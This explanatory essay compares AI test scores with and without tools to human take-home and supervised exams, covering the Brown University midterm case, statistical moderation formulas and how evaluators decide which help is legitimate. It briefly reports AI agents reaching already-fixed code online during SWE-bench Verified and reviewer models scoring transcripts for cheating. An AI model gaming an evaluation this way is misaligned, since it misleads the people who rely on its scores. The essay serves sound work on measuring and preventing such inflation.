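# Comparing AI test scores with and without tools to estimate how much help inflates them

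## Supervised exams, take-home exams and AI tests with tools

Evaluators can estimate how much outside help adds to an AI model's test score by giving it the same tasks with and without tools and subtracting the unassisted score from the tool-permitted one. In the unassisted run, the model has no tools or other help and relies on its own reasoning and what it retained from training. In the tool-permitted run, it may use stated tools, such as a search engine or a program that executes code. Teachers make a similar comparison between marks that students earned at home and marks from an exam room. Some exam boards also apply statistical moderation, which rescales a group's unsupervised marks to match the mean and spread of its supervised exam marks.

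### The Brown University exams

In spring 2026, Roberto Serrano replaced the usual in-person midterm in Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory, an advanced undergraduate course at Brown University, with a take-home exam. He did so because many students were still anxious about sitting in a classroom after a gunman killed two students on campus the previous December. The exam was closed-book and students signed an honor code, but nobody supervised them. According to *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* (Gioino, 2026), the 86 students who took it averaged 96 out of 100, and 40 of them scored 100. Past midterm averages had ranged from 65 to 80, and Serrano had made this exam harder than usual.

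His graders ran the questions through ChatGPT. It gave a convoluted argument for a problem that has a short, direct proof, and the same argument appeared in dozens of the students' papers. Serrano told the class that the final would be in person and that the midterm would count only if its grades were distributed roughly like the final's. Eighteen students then dropped the course, and nine more stayed enrolled but missed the final, according to the Inside Higher Ed report excerpted in beSpacific's *Brown Professor Suspects Majority of His Class Used AI to Cheat*. (Gioino counts all 27 as drops.) The 59 who took the final averaged 48.6, and Serrano voided the midterm.

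The average fell from 96 on the midterm to 48.6 on the final, a drop of 47.4 points, or 48 in the reports that give the final's average as 48. Factors other than outside help on the midterm contributed a good deal to that drop, so it doesn't measure how much the help added.

Students had practically unlimited time for the midterm but only three hours for the final, so an honest student who works slowly would have scored lower on the final. The questions also differed, and nobody gave both exams to one group under the same conditions, so the difference in difficulty is unknown.

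The two exams also had different groups of test-takers, because 27 students did not sit the final. Svrluga (2026) reported in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* that 22 of them had scored 100 on the midterm. The average on the final would have been about 33 if all 27 had taken it and scored zero, and about 65 if they had all scored 100. The drop for the whole class could therefore be anywhere from 31 to 63 points. The upper part of that range seems likelier, because students who expected to do well had less reason to skip the final.

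Earlier years suggest a much smaller figure. The take-home average was 16 to 31 points above the usual midterm average. The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams* (2026) put the top of the usual range at 85, which would reduce the 16 points to 11. The rest of the 47.4 points is how far the final average fell below the usual midterm average, and help on a midterm cannot directly explain a low average on a supervised final. The average on the final had never before fallen below 65.

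So something else was wrong with this class or this final. The course normally drew at most 30 students, and Serrano attributed the jump to 86 to the promise of take-home exams. If that promise attracted weaker students, they would have scored below the usual range on an honest midterm, and help added more than the comparison with earlier years suggests. Students may also have learned less because AI was doing their weekly exercises. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* describes a study of more than 26,000 school students in central China. The study found that six months after students began using AI, homework scores had risen by 18 percent and exam scores had fallen by 20 percent. Such lost learning widens the gap by lowering the supervised mark, not by raising the unsupervised one. Anxiety about the exam room would have the same effect.

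Some of the help came from classmates rather than AI. Serrano told The Brown Daily Herald that students who often studied together handed in "absolutely identical" papers and lost points on the same questions.

There is still little doubt that students cheated. Tom's Hardware's *Professor suspected AI-powered cheating on take-home midterms, makes finals in-person* reports that only two of the 59 finished within 10 percent of their midterm score, and that three students who had scored 100 on the midterm scored zero on the final. Yisu (2026), in *AI × LEARNING*, a digest for teaching staff at Duke Kunshan University, compared the two averages to argue that unsupervised exams of the old design can no longer carry much weight in a grade. The Brown figures are enough for that argument, which needs only a large effect, but they do not give the size of the effect, which is needed to correct a mark.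 They are even less useful for correcting an individual student's mark. The best performer on the final scored 95 on both exams, so deducting 47 points from that student's midterm would have been clearly wrong.

### What a take-home exam is good for

Serrano also liked the take-home format for its almost unlimited time, which, regardless of the shooting, let him set harder questions and see how far students could go. *Professor denounces mass AI fraud on an exam at Brown University* (Pascual, 2026) reported that for this midterm he changed some assumptions of models from the lectures and asked students to prove whether certain statements still held. That is closer to an economist's work than most of what fits into a three-hour exam. A supervised exam is somewhat shorter and less realistic, but it lets the examiner know who did the work.

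AI evaluators face a similar tradeoff. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, recommends test conditions that reflect, as far as is practical, how people will use the model. It also recommends disabling internet access where a test does not need it, because models may search for the answers online. These recommendations conflict when users will give the model a search engine. Like examiners, evaluators need to know who did the work, which here means whether an answer came from the model's reasoning or from a page it found.

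### Permission and enforcement

Arguments about take-home exams often fail to separate what help the rules permit from whether anything besides the rules stops candidates from using more. The rules for Serrano's midterm were as strict about help as those for an in-person exam, but almost nothing else kept candidates from breaking them.

Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, base their account of university assessment on the difference between discursive and structural changes. A change is discursive if it relies only on instructions that students remain free to ignore, and structural if it alters the mechanics of the task. Their main example of a discursive change is the "traffic light" scheme, in which a university labels each assignment according to how much AI use it permits. Unlike real traffic lights, these labels are not backed by enforcement, and Corbin and colleagues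 call the resulting false sense of security an "enforcement illusion". Princeton's faculty made a structural change in May 2026. Copying was already forbidden, but the faculty voted to put proctors in every exam room, ending a 133-year tradition of unsupervised exams.

Carrigan (2026), in *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes*, finds the distinction useful but the conclusion overstated. He argues that if most students want to learn and follow the rules, clear instructions will guide them and also let a university pursue misconduct more precisely. This is a fair defence of instructions as a way to reduce cheating, but it is less useful for estimating how much help remains, because examiners don't know how many students obeyed the instructions or how much help the marks reflect.

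### The parts of an AI test

Both questions also arise for AI systems, which are tested with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. In SWE-bench Verified, a well-known example, the model has to repair real faults in code from open-source software projects. A grading program then runs the project's tests. A repair passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking those that already worked, as the AI company Anthropic explains in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

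A language model alone produces only text. A tool is an external function that the model can call, such as a web browser or a program that executes code. Retrieval means fetching text from outside the model, from the open web or a fixed collection of documents, and adding it to what the model reads before it answers. In recall, by contrast, the model relies on what it learned in training. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop and decides after each result what to do next. Tools make more tasks possible, but they also let models reach the right answer in ways the evaluator never intended. NIST, the US standards institute, considers this problem particularly acute for agents.

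The harness is the software around the model that supplies the instructions, tools and budget, and records what happens. Anthropic distinguishes an evaluation harness, which sets tasks and grades results, from an agent harness, which lets the model act, though people often use "harness" for both. An agent's score depends on both the model and its harness, so changing the harness can raise or lower the same model's score.

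The last item is the transcript, the full record of an attempt at a task, including the model's messages, its tool calls and their results. Serrano had only finished proofs and had to infer from their style how they were produced. An evaluator with a complete transcript can check whether the model opened a page containing the solution. There may be too many transcripts for people to read, so NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has reviewer models score them against a list of known kinds of cheating.

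With these terms, each combination of permission and enforcement has an exam version and an AI version.

| Help the rules permit | What enforces the limit | Exam | AI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The setting | Closed-book paper in a supervised room | Run with no tools |
| Some | The setting | Supervised paper with approved books or notes | Sandboxed run |
| None or some | Instructions only | Brown's take-home midterm | Open-web run limited only by instructions |
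| Any | No limit to enforce | Take-home paper with search and AI allowed | Open-web run without limits |

A sandboxed run is a tool-permitted run whose tools can reach only material that the evaluator has chosen. The International Network uses "sandboxing" differently, to mean the security measure of isolating an agent so that it cannot affect the rest of a computer system. An agent isolated in that sense can still have a live internet connection, in which case its test belongs in the third or fourth row of the table.

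Mistakes are easiest to make in the third row, because an evaluator can intend to set a limit and wrongly believe it is in place. CAISI previously gave agents internet access during SWE-bench Verified so that they could install the software packages the tasks required. NIST describes how this access also let agents reach newer versions of the code, which the projects' developers had already fixed. This is like letting students into a library during an exam to get a calculator when the answers are also on the shelf.

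The fourth row, an open-web run without limits, is no worse than the others. It may be the right test for learning what a model can do with everything its users will have. Its score becomes misleading when someone reads it as a measure of unaided reasoning.

### The score gap and inflation

For a set of tasks that a model attempts under both conditions:

score gap = tool-permitted score − unassisted score

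The gap between a model's scores with and without tools measures the effect of help more cleanly than the drop at Brown does. Both runs can use identical tasks, no candidate withdraws between them, and the evaluator can keep the model unchanged, so it has not learned less in the meantime. A model's output varies between attempts, so evaluators usually run several attempts at each task.

Inflation is the part of a score that comes from help the test's purpose excludes. Subtracting the score without tools from the score with tools is not enough to measure it, because the test's purpose can't be inferred from the two scores. BrowseComp, a benchmark that Anthropic cites, tests whether agents can find obscure facts across the open web. Removing the search tool removes most of the ability being tested, so the gap could be very large with no inflation at all. The 96 at Brown would likewise have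 been a sound result if Serrano had wanted to know what his students could prove with ChatGPT. Before interpreting the gap, someone has to define the target ability, which is what the test is meant to measure, and decide which help to exclude.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 science questions correctly without tools and 85 with them, a gap of 25 points. If the test is meant to measure how well the model answers with ordinary reference material, most of that gap is legitimate. But if the transcripts show that the model copied eight of the newly correct answers from a published answer key, the inflation is eight points, about a third of the gap.

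If the test is meant to measure what the model can work out without search, the inflation may be the full 25 points or more. Search results sometimes mislead a model on questions it would otherwise have got right. If that happened on five questions, search must have supplied 30 correct answers to bring the total to 85, so the inflation is 30 points rather than 25. The two totals are the same in all these cases, so an evaluator has to compare the runs question by question and read the transcripts to tell the cases apart.

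## How a supervised exam is used to correct unsupervised marks

In Australia and several other places, a student's final result in a school subject combines an exam with earlier coursework. Teachers set and mark the coursework themselves, so 75 from a generous teacher may reflect weaker work than 65 from a strict one. Statistical moderation corrects for this by using the exam, which everyone sits under the same conditions, to put coursework marks from different schools on a common scale.

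Exam boards designed the method to correct for easy tasks and lenient marking. Outside help is harder to correct for, because a lenient teacher is usually lenient towards the whole class, whereas help may reach only some students and may raise some marks more than others.

### The linear formula

The simplest kind of moderation uses a straight line to turn each coursework mark into a moderated mark, M:

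M = a + b × mark

Two requirements settle what a and b have to be. Within each school group, the moderated marks must have the same mean as the exam marks and the same standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of how widely marks spread around their mean. Adding a to every mark leaves the spread alone, and multiplying every mark by b multiplies the spread by b, so b must equal SD(exam)/SD(coursework). The mean of the moderated marks is then a + b × mean(coursework). For this to equal mean(exam), a must be mean(exam) − b × mean(coursework). Putting both values back into the line gives the formula:

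M = mean(exam) + [SD(exam)/SD(coursework)] × (mark − mean(coursework))

A student who was one standard deviation above the class average in coursework therefore ends up one standard deviation above the class's exam average.

*Assessment moderation*, a guide from the New South Wales Education Standards Authority (NESA), includes marks for a class of six that can also go through this formula. The coursework marks have a mean of 66 and an SD of 16.64, and the exam marks have a mean of 68.17 and an SD of 14.68. Each coursework mark above or below the mean therefore becomes 14.68/16.64, or 0.882, of a moderated mark. Student A was 24 marks above the coursework mean and gets 68.17 + 0.882 × 24 = 89.3.

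| Student | Coursework | Exam | Moderated by the linear formula | Moderated by New South Wales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 92 | 89.3 | 92 |
| B | 78 | 72 | 78.8 | 77 |
| C | 75 | 80 | 76.1 | 74 |
| D | 58 | 60 | 61.1 | 59 |
| E | 55 | 50 | 58.5 | 57 |
| F | 40 | 55 | 45.2 | 50 |

Most of the class gains under the linear formula because the exam marks were slightly higher on average. They were also less spread out, so F gains the most and A loses a little. If the teacher had given everyone ten extra coursework marks, the moderated marks would be the same, because the class mean would have risen by ten and each student's distance from it would not have changed.

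### New South Wales and Victoria

New South Wales uses a quadratic curve instead of a straight line. NESA makes the mean of a group's moderated marks equal its exam mean and the highest moderated mark equal the highest exam mark. It also matches the lowest marks, though this isn't always possible when the two sets of marks are distributed very differently. In the class of six, the curve gives F 50, the lowest exam mark, instead of the 45.2 given by the straight line. It also shrinks the gap between E and F from 15 marks to 7 and widens the gap between A and B from 12 to 15.

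Victoria's curriculum and assessment authority, VCAA, matches a school's marks to its students' "external scores" at four points: the top score, the median and the two quartiles, which mark off the top and bottom quarters of the group. The external score is the exam result or, in a few subjects, the exam result combined with a general achievement test. A school with only a handful of students in a subject is advised to pair with another school, because a few marks are a poor guide to how a school's marking compares with the rest of the state.

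Both states keep the students in each group in the order their school ranked them. This ranking is the main thing coursework adds to an exam. Students in one group did the same tasks under the same conditions, so their marks are comparable with each other even when they are not comparable with another school's marks. The board needs the exam only to work out where the group as a whole belongs on the state's scale. If it changed each student's coursework mark to match that student's exam mark, it would count the exam twice.

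The correction may still be wrong for any particular student. C beat B by eight marks in the exam, but the school had ranked B higher, so B gets a moderated 77 and C gets 74. VCAA states that the exam scores of the whole group determine the adjustment to a student's mark, and that a school's top-ranked student keeps the top moderated score regardless of their exam result. Moderation can show that a class's coursework marks were ten marks too high on average, but it gives no reason to think that B's mark in particular was ten too high.

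### Which line to draw

Instead of matching the standard deviations, a statistician predicting exam marks from coursework would normally fit a straight line by ordinary regression. The slope of this line is r × SD(exam)/SD(coursework), where r is the correlation between the two sets of marks. The correlation is 1 if the marks lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. With a correlation of 0.6, regression produces moderated marks that are only 60 percent as spread out as the exam marks, so strong students lose marks and weak students gain them because coursework is an imperfect predictor.

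That makes sense for a forecast but seems unfair as a way of awarding marks. It also treats the coursework mark as exact and puts all the error in the exam. A structural regression line treats both marks as imperfect measures of one underlying level of attainment and estimates how that attainment translates from one scale to the other. If the two marks are equally reliable, the line's slope is SD(exam)/SD(coursework), as in the moderation formula. If coursework is less reliable, the slope should be steeper, because more of the spread in coursework marks is noise. Finding the right slope therefore requires estimating how much error each mark contains.

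Good (1988), in *A method of moderation of school-based assessments*, compared several ways of transforming teachers' marks for GCSEs, the exams most pupils in England take at 16. Good concluded that exam boards should use a structural regression line and generally prefer the adjusted mark to either the teacher's original mark or an outside moderator's mark. It is easy to accept that the teacher's and moderator's marks reflect the same underlying attainment, because both are judging the same kind of evidence. This is harder to accept for a term's project and a three-hour exam, which are different performances, and a student may really be better at one than the other.

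### The case against moderation in Queensland

That difference was one reason the Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER) advised Queensland against statistical moderation when it reviewed the state's senior assessment. Under the redesigned system, three school assessments worth 10 marks each and an external assessment worth 30 add up to a result out of 60. ACER's *FAQ 2*, written in July 2015, gives four reasons for adding these marks without rescaling them.

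The reviewers thought it would be enough for the state authority to approve each school's assessments before students took them and check the marking afterwards, since the marks would then already be comparable. These checks address lenient marking well but outside help poorly. Someone who checks the marking of an essay can tell whether the essay deserved its mark, but usually not who wrote it.

The reviewers also objected that moderation would require a full external exam in every subject, including those that don't suit one, and that the public already struggled to understand Queensland's existing scaling procedures. They also rejected the argument that Queensland should moderate because other states did. They saw the practice as part of a peculiarly Australian habit of combining results from different subjects to rank university applicants.

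The last objection applies wherever moderation is used. Moderation treats school marks and exam marks as equivalent, but they record different performances, perhaps judged by different criteria. A system could justify the rescaling by making the two parts equivalent in content and form. But the exam would then add little to what the coursework had already shown, and ACER considered gathering new and different evidence to be one purpose of external assessment. An exam that complements coursework well is therefore less suitable for correcting coursework marks.

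### What the correction assumes

An examiner who wants to use the formula to remove the effect of outside help, whether from students' marks or from the scores of AI models, has to assume four things:

- Coursework and exam measure the same ability.
- The exam measures that ability soundly for this group.
- Help shifts marks in a regular way within the group.
- No student's rank in the group depends on help.

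If a whole class does badly in the exam for an irrelevant reason, such as losing 20 minutes to a fire alarm, the formula lowers their coursework marks as well.

The effect of help can be "regular" even when some students gain more than others. Suppose help closes a fifth of the distance between each student's unaided mark and 100, so that 40 becomes 52 and 90 becomes 92. The weaker student gains six times as much as the stronger one, but the aided mark is still a straight-line function of the unaided one (20 + 0.8 × unaided mark), so the formula reverses it exactly. If the gains are less even but keep students in the same order, a straight line will correct only part of the effect. Matching at several points, as Victoria does, will correct more of it.

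No version of moderation can correct for help that moves one student past another. Suppose F, the weakest in the class of six, gets someone else to do the coursework and receives 80 instead of 40, while all the exam marks stay the same. The linear formula gives F 76.9 instead of 45.2. The moderated marks must still add up to 409, the total of the exam marks, so the other students lose the 32 marks that F gains. E loses 11 marks, D 10, C 5, B 4 and A less than one. In a larger class, more students would share the loss.

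The boards' safeguards help the classmates more than they improve accuracy. Both states set aside students whose exam marks are far lower than expected from their coursework. NESA then calculates the adjustment from the rest of the group and applies it to everyone, including the excluded student. In the example, doing this with the linear formula cuts the classmates' combined loss from 32 marks to 10, but raises F's moderated mark to 80.7. The rule is humane to a student who was ill or panicked in the exam, but no one can tell that student apart from F from the marks alone.

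### Unsupervised exams before ChatGPT

*A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments* (Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs, 2020) is the best overview of the older evidence. It pooled 109 comparisons from 49 studies with about 100,000 participants. Scores were 0.20 standard deviations higher without supervision (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.31), enough to move an average test-taker from the 50th percentile to the 58th. The difference was significantly smaller on tests whose answers are hard to look up online, which suggests that a good part of it came from people looking things up.

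The correlation between supervised and unsupervised scores is more informative than the shift in the average, which is easy to correct. Adding a constant to one set of scores, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the correlation unchanged, so the linear formula cannot correct whatever keeps it below 1. Steger and colleagues could estimate the correlation from only five of the studies, with 1,280 participants. In the 2018 preprint of their paper, they estimated it at 0.58, with an interval from 0.38 to 0.78, and described the changes in rank order as considerable.

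But two supervised tests don't agree perfectly either, because people have good and bad days and no two tests cover quite the same material. We can't infer much about help from a correlation of 0.58 between unsupervised and supervised marks until someone measures how well supervised tests agree with each other.

*Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning* (Chan and Ahn, 2023) compares the in-person and online exam marks of about 2,000 students in 18 courses at a large public university in the American Midwest. Because of the pandemic, these students took in-person exams in the first half of the spring 2020 semester and unsupervised online exams in the second. The correlation between students' in-person and online marks was positive in every course and averaged 0.59. In semesters taught entirely in person, the correlation between marks in the two halves was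 0.74.

If marks are roughly normally distributed, two exams with a correlation of 0.74 put a random pair of students in the same order about 77 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent at a correlation of 0.59. Most of the disagreement in ranking would therefore have occurred even if every exam had been supervised. The remaining difference is uncertain, because in the nine courses with data from both kinds of semester, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.74, and that difference was not statistically significant. Lockdown may also have made the online marks less reliable in ways unrelated to help, since students were under stress and many instructors had never taught or examined online.

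Chan and Ahn also looked for signs that weaker students cheated more. If students who did badly in person cheated more online, their online marks would depend less on their in-person marks, so a graph of online marks against in-person marks would be flatter for weaker students than for stronger ones. They found no sign of this, and concluded that cheating was either uncommon or, more probably, did little to raise marks. They argued that a student who has skipped the lectures does not know the material well enough to make much use of a textbook during an exam.

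This is encouraging for anyone who wants to moderate such marks, but the line would bend only if cheating depended on ability. If cheating were equally common at every ability level, the line would stay straight and the correlation would fall, and the observed correlation was somewhat lower. If everyone gained the same amount, neither the line's shape nor the correlation would change, though the formula would then work perfectly. Chan and Ahn acknowledge that their data also fit nearly universal cheating.

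The stakes are higher in job selection. *Comparing Proctored and Unproctored Cognitive Ability Testing in High‐Stakes Personnel Selection* (Norrøne and Nordmo, 2025) reports on 537 candidates for the Norwegian Armed Forces who took one set of ability tests at home and two under supervision. The home results agreed with the supervised results about as well as the two supervised sets agreed with each other. Candidates had a motive to cheat, but perhaps a weak one if they knew that supervised tests would follow. Answers to general ability tests are also harder to look up than answers to knowledge tests.

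Where answers are easy to find, it may be better to identify the people who looked them up than to correct a whole group. Steger, Schroeders and Wilhelm gave 315 people a knowledge test, first online without supervision and then in a laboratory, to see which signs predicted cheating. The best predictors came from the answers themselves and from records of how people behaved during the test. Traditional self-report questionnaires did not help. Unlike moderation, which corrects the whole group, such records could let a teacher leave honest students' marks unchanged.

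### Marks since ChatGPT

All of this evidence concerns help from notes, websites and other people. The argument that a textbook is little use to an unprepared student is much weaker for a language model, which can answer questions the student doesn't understand. It can also answer questions that are hard to look up because they are new.

Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, studied about 507,000 grades from 319 courses at a large public university in Texas between 2018 and 2025. He used syllabuses for autumn 2022, published before ChatGPT came out, to calculate the share of each course's tasks that involved writing or coding, the work AI does best. The proportion of A grades, which averaged 44 percent in 2022, rose 13 percentage points more in courses with a larger share of these tasks than in courses with a smaller share.

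The 13 points are the estimated difference between the rise in a course made up entirely of writing and coding and the rise in a course with none. Writing and coding accounted for 24 percent of tasks in the average course, which implies an extra rise of about three points there. The actual share of A grades across all the courses rose by about four points, from 44 to 48 percent.

Better learning could also have raised grades, so Chirikov checked whether the rise depended on homework. In courses where take-home work counted for no more than the median 30 percent of the grade, exposure to AI made almost no difference to the proportion of A grades. In courses that gave homework more weight, the effect was 16 points larger, again comparing a course of only writing and coding with a course that had none. If students had become better writers and programmers, their grades should have risen in courses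 with supervised exams too. Chirikov also checked oral presentations, where AI helps less, and found no comparable rise in courses with more of them. Chirikov notes that Hausman and colleagues had already found higher and more tightly bunched grades at an Israeli university in courses assessed at home.

When coursework marks bunch together, moderation magnifies the small differences between them, because the formula divides by the standard deviation (SD) of the coursework marks. Suppose the exam marks have an SD of 15. If help shrinks the SD of the coursework marks from 15 to 5, a difference of one coursework mark becomes three moderated marks, even if it only reflects a marker's mood. VCAA warns teachers that when strong students bunch near 100 percent, good ones look equal to excellent ones. Moderation cannot separate them again, so at Brown it would have given the same corrected mark to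 all 40 students who had scored 100 on the take-home midterm.

In Chirikov's data, grades within a course became more tightly bunched as exposure to AI increased, but this happened about as much in courses with little homework as in courses with a lot. The evidence that take-home help raised the number of A grades is therefore stronger than the evidence that it caused the bunching.

Despite his findings, Chirikov warns against going back to exams for everything in Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* (2026). He says this would narrow both what universities measure and what they teach, because long projects don't fit into a short test. Moderating project marks against an exam has a milder form of the same problem, since the mark a good project gets depends on the exam results, even though the projects still determine how students are ranked.

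*Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) examines 1,066 grades from five years of a compulsory course in organisation and leadership at a Norwegian business school. From 2021 to 2024, students took the exam at home and could use any resources, including AI once it was available. In 2025, the school replaced this with a supervised, in-person exam without any aids. The learning outcomes, lead examiner and grading criteria stayed the same, and the examiners discussed how to avoid penalising the 2025 students for less polished prose. The failure rate rose to 18.4 percent, from between about 3 and 6 percent in earlier years. There were fewer Bs and Cs, but the proportion of As hardly changed.

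The paper suggests that AI had been helping weaker students pass. That may be partly true, but the failure rate was already low in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If AI had been the main reason so few students failed at home, failures should have been clearly more common before it arrived. The take-home format probably explains much of the low failure rate, because it gave students more time and access to their books and spared them the nerves of an exam hall, as the paper acknowledges. As at Brown, students may also have scored lower under supervision because they had learned less.

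Whatever the cause, a flat deduction from the take-home grades would have been unfair to the best students, as it would have been at Brown. The linear formula would work better because it can stretch the lower part of the range while barely changing the top. But it would be fair only if students of similar ability had gained similar amounts from taking the exam at home. The Norwegian grades can't be used to check this, because each cohort took only one kind of exam.

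Comparing the same students with and without AI requires an experiment. *Students' Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams* describes one from spring 2025, in which 112 students in a graduate statistics course at Georgia Tech were randomly assigned to two groups. One group could use AI in the first midterm and the other in the second. This design is the nearest human counterpart to running an AI model with and without tools. Screen-recording software supervised both midterms, and everyone could consult notes and course materials, so AI was the only difference in the help allowed.

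The two groups' median scores did not differ significantly on the first midterm, but the group with AI had a significantly higher median on the second. The paper also reports that AI raised scores at the lower and upper quartiles of the second midterm, but the two groups' confidence intervals overlap at both quartiles and don't support this. Students who used AI more often or for longer did not do better, once the analysis controlled for other behaviour such as consulting the course materials.

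The paper's explanation is that the second group had time to learn from the first group's experience and used AI more skilfully. A simpler explanation is that the second group happened to be slightly stronger. Suppose AI adds *a* points on either midterm, and the second group is already *d* points better. The group with AI would then lead by *a* − *d* points on the first midterm and *a* + *d* on the second, so a constant benefit from AI would produce a small lead followed by a larger one. Random assignment makes a large *d* unlikely, but a small one would not be surprising with fewer than 60 students in each group, and some students left the course before the end.

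Because each group took one midterm with AI and one without, averaging the two leads would cancel d and give an estimate of a. The average would not show whether the benefit of AI was constant. If the paper's explanation is right, the same tool helped little on the first midterm and noticeably more on the second a few weeks later, in the same course with the same teacher. A correction based on the first midterm would then have been too small for the second.

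## Deciding what the test measures and which help is legitimate

The Georgia Tech experiment treated notes as an ordinary part of doing statistics and measured the help that came from AI. Someone evaluating an AI has to make the same kind of choice about every tool, and the right choice depends on what the score is for.

### One chemistry question and three purposes

Suppose a benchmark question describes a chemist who followed a standard procedure and got only 12 percent of the expected product. The model is told what went into the flask and at what temperature, and must work out what went wrong and how many grams of one ingredient the chemist should add next time. A good answer requires an understanding of the reaction, one or two physical constants and some arithmetic. Suppose also that the original case and its solution are on a chemists' web forum.

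An evaluator who wants to know how much chemistry the model knows should give it no search engine, but a calculator can be legitimate help. Without one, the model could identify the fault and still lose points because it multiplied incorrectly, which has little to do with chemistry. The points a calculator added by preventing such errors would not be inflation, so the unassisted score may be too low even for a test of knowledge.

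An evaluator who wants to know what a chemist can get done with the product should give the model the product's tools. If these include web search, looking up a boiling point is part of the service. Whether copying the forum post is legitimate help depends on which problems the question stands in for. If it stands in for new problems, such as a reaction that failed yesterday and that no post explains, copying the post doesn't show that the model can explain them, even though the rules allowed search. But if most users ask about familiar failures that others have already discussed, finding the post is the help they want.

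The same skill could help someone make a toxic compound. To estimate the most that person could achieve, the evaluator should provide every tool they could plausibly get, allow many attempts and consider switching off the safeguards that make a model refuse. A published solution would also help a misuser, but an ordinary search engine would find it too. Measuring how much the model adds to the danger requires comparing people who have the model with people who have only what was available before. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this a human uplift study.

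The people a model is compared with also need to suit the test's purpose. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe the choices at the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). Experts with plenty of time and web access might represent the upper limit of human ability, while novices under time pressure are closer to an average user without AI. They recommend agreeing on the baseline in detail with the people who will use the results, so that everyone knows beforehand whether a model that beats it is a cause for concern.

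### Kinds of help

The US National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004) covers adapting large-scale school tests for students with disabilities or limited English. Its chapter *Articulating Validation Arguments* separates target skills, which the test should measure, from ancillary skills, which a student needs to show them. Reading the question is an ancillary skill in a maths test. Arithmetic can be either, so the US national maths assessment allowed calculators on about a third of the test and forbade them on the rest.

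Help with an ancillary skill removes an obstacle, but help with a target skill does the candidate's work. The table applies this distinction to the chemistry question.

| Kind of help | To learn what the model knows | To learn what a user can get done | To learn the most a misuser could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Allow, unless arithmetic is a target skill | Allow if the product offers it | Allow |
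| Looking up facts | Exclude | Allow if the product offers it | Allow |
| Finding the finished answer | Exclude | Exclude, unless users' own problems have published answers | Exclude, unless the misuser's problem has a published answer |
| Extra attempts or computing time | One attempt, with enough time to finish | As much as users would pay for and could check | As much as a misuser could afford and check |
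| A better harness | Repair faults only | Use the product's own | Use the best that a skilled person could build |
| Other models | Exclude | Allow if the product uses them | Allow those a misuser could get |
| People | Exclude | Allow what an ordinary user contributes | Allow those a misuser could recruit |

A fact such as a boiling point is useful for many reactions, while a finished answer in a forum post usually helps with only one problem. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman use the term "solution contamination" for access to information that improperly reveals a task's solution. Whether the access is improper depends on the purpose of the test.

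Extra attempts are easy to overvalue. Suppose a model solves the chemistry question on one attempt in five, and the attempts are independent. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent, so at least one will be correct 89 percent of the time. If the question were multiple choice with four options, random guessing would do even better, at 94 percent. The user benefits only if they can recognise the right answer among the ten. A chemist can test suggestions in the laboratory, but each test takes time and materials, so allowing three attempts might be reasonable and allowing thirty might not. A programmer with a reliable automatic check could use thousands of attempts.

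Extra computing time is less suspect than the other kinds of help because the model still does all the work. The International Network notes that more reasoning effort generally improves performance at a higher cost, and that the effect can be especially strong in advanced mathematics. An evaluator should limit computing time if speed is part of the ability being tested or if users would not pay for more, but otherwise has little reason to exclude it.

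A harness's details matter more than its overall quality. A harness that cuts off the end of the question lowers the score for no good reason, and the evaluator should fix it whatever the purpose of the test. If the instructions contain hints about the benchmark's own questions, they raise the score without making the model better at new ones. As Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out, anyone can get a model to 100 percent by putting the correct answers in its instructions. To avoid milder versions of this mistake, the International Network tells evaluators to try out instructions and settings on different questions from those used for the final score.

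If the harness passes hard questions to a stronger model, the score measures the two models together. That is fine when the product works the same way, but the score reveals little about the weaker model. Similarly, a user who tells the model which solvent was in the flask is giving the kind of help users normally give, but an expert who rejects two wrong diagnoses before the model reaches the right one is supplying some of the chemical knowledge.

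### Help that raises everyone's score

Deciding which skills are ancillary is often harder than in the calculator example. Educators have argued about this for decades when discussing accommodations. These are changes to a test, such as allowing extra time or reading the questions aloud, that help students with disabilities or limited English show what they can do. Some cases are simple. Cuff, Keys and colleagues (2025) note in *Extra time in assessments*, a review for England's exams regulator, that a calculator would be inappropriate in an exam meant to test calculation.

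Some kinds of help cannot be judged until someone defines more precisely what the test measures. Reading a comprehension passage aloud is legitimate if the test measures only understanding, but not if it also measures decoding, or turning written words into spoken ones. *Articulating Validation Arguments* found that the official framework for the US national reading assessment did not specify whether decoding was included. Evaluators face the same problem with an AI benchmark whose designers never specified whether search is part of the ability being tested.

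Even a clear definition of what a test measures is somebody's choice. Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025) argue in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups* that people can accept the test developer's definition or question whether it unfairly excludes some ways of showing knowledge. An evaluator who uses an old benchmark for a new purpose should not assume that its original definition still fits.

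Extra time is a harder case than a calculator, because many students without a disability would also score higher with it. One proposed criterion, the interaction hypothesis, holds that a proper accommodation raises the scores of students who need it and leaves other students' scores unchanged. The reasoning is that students who don't need more time are already doing their best within the limit. Sireci, Li and Scarpati reviewed the research in *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance* and seldom found the predicted pattern. In most of the relevant studies, all groups gained, but students with disabilities or limited English generally gained more.

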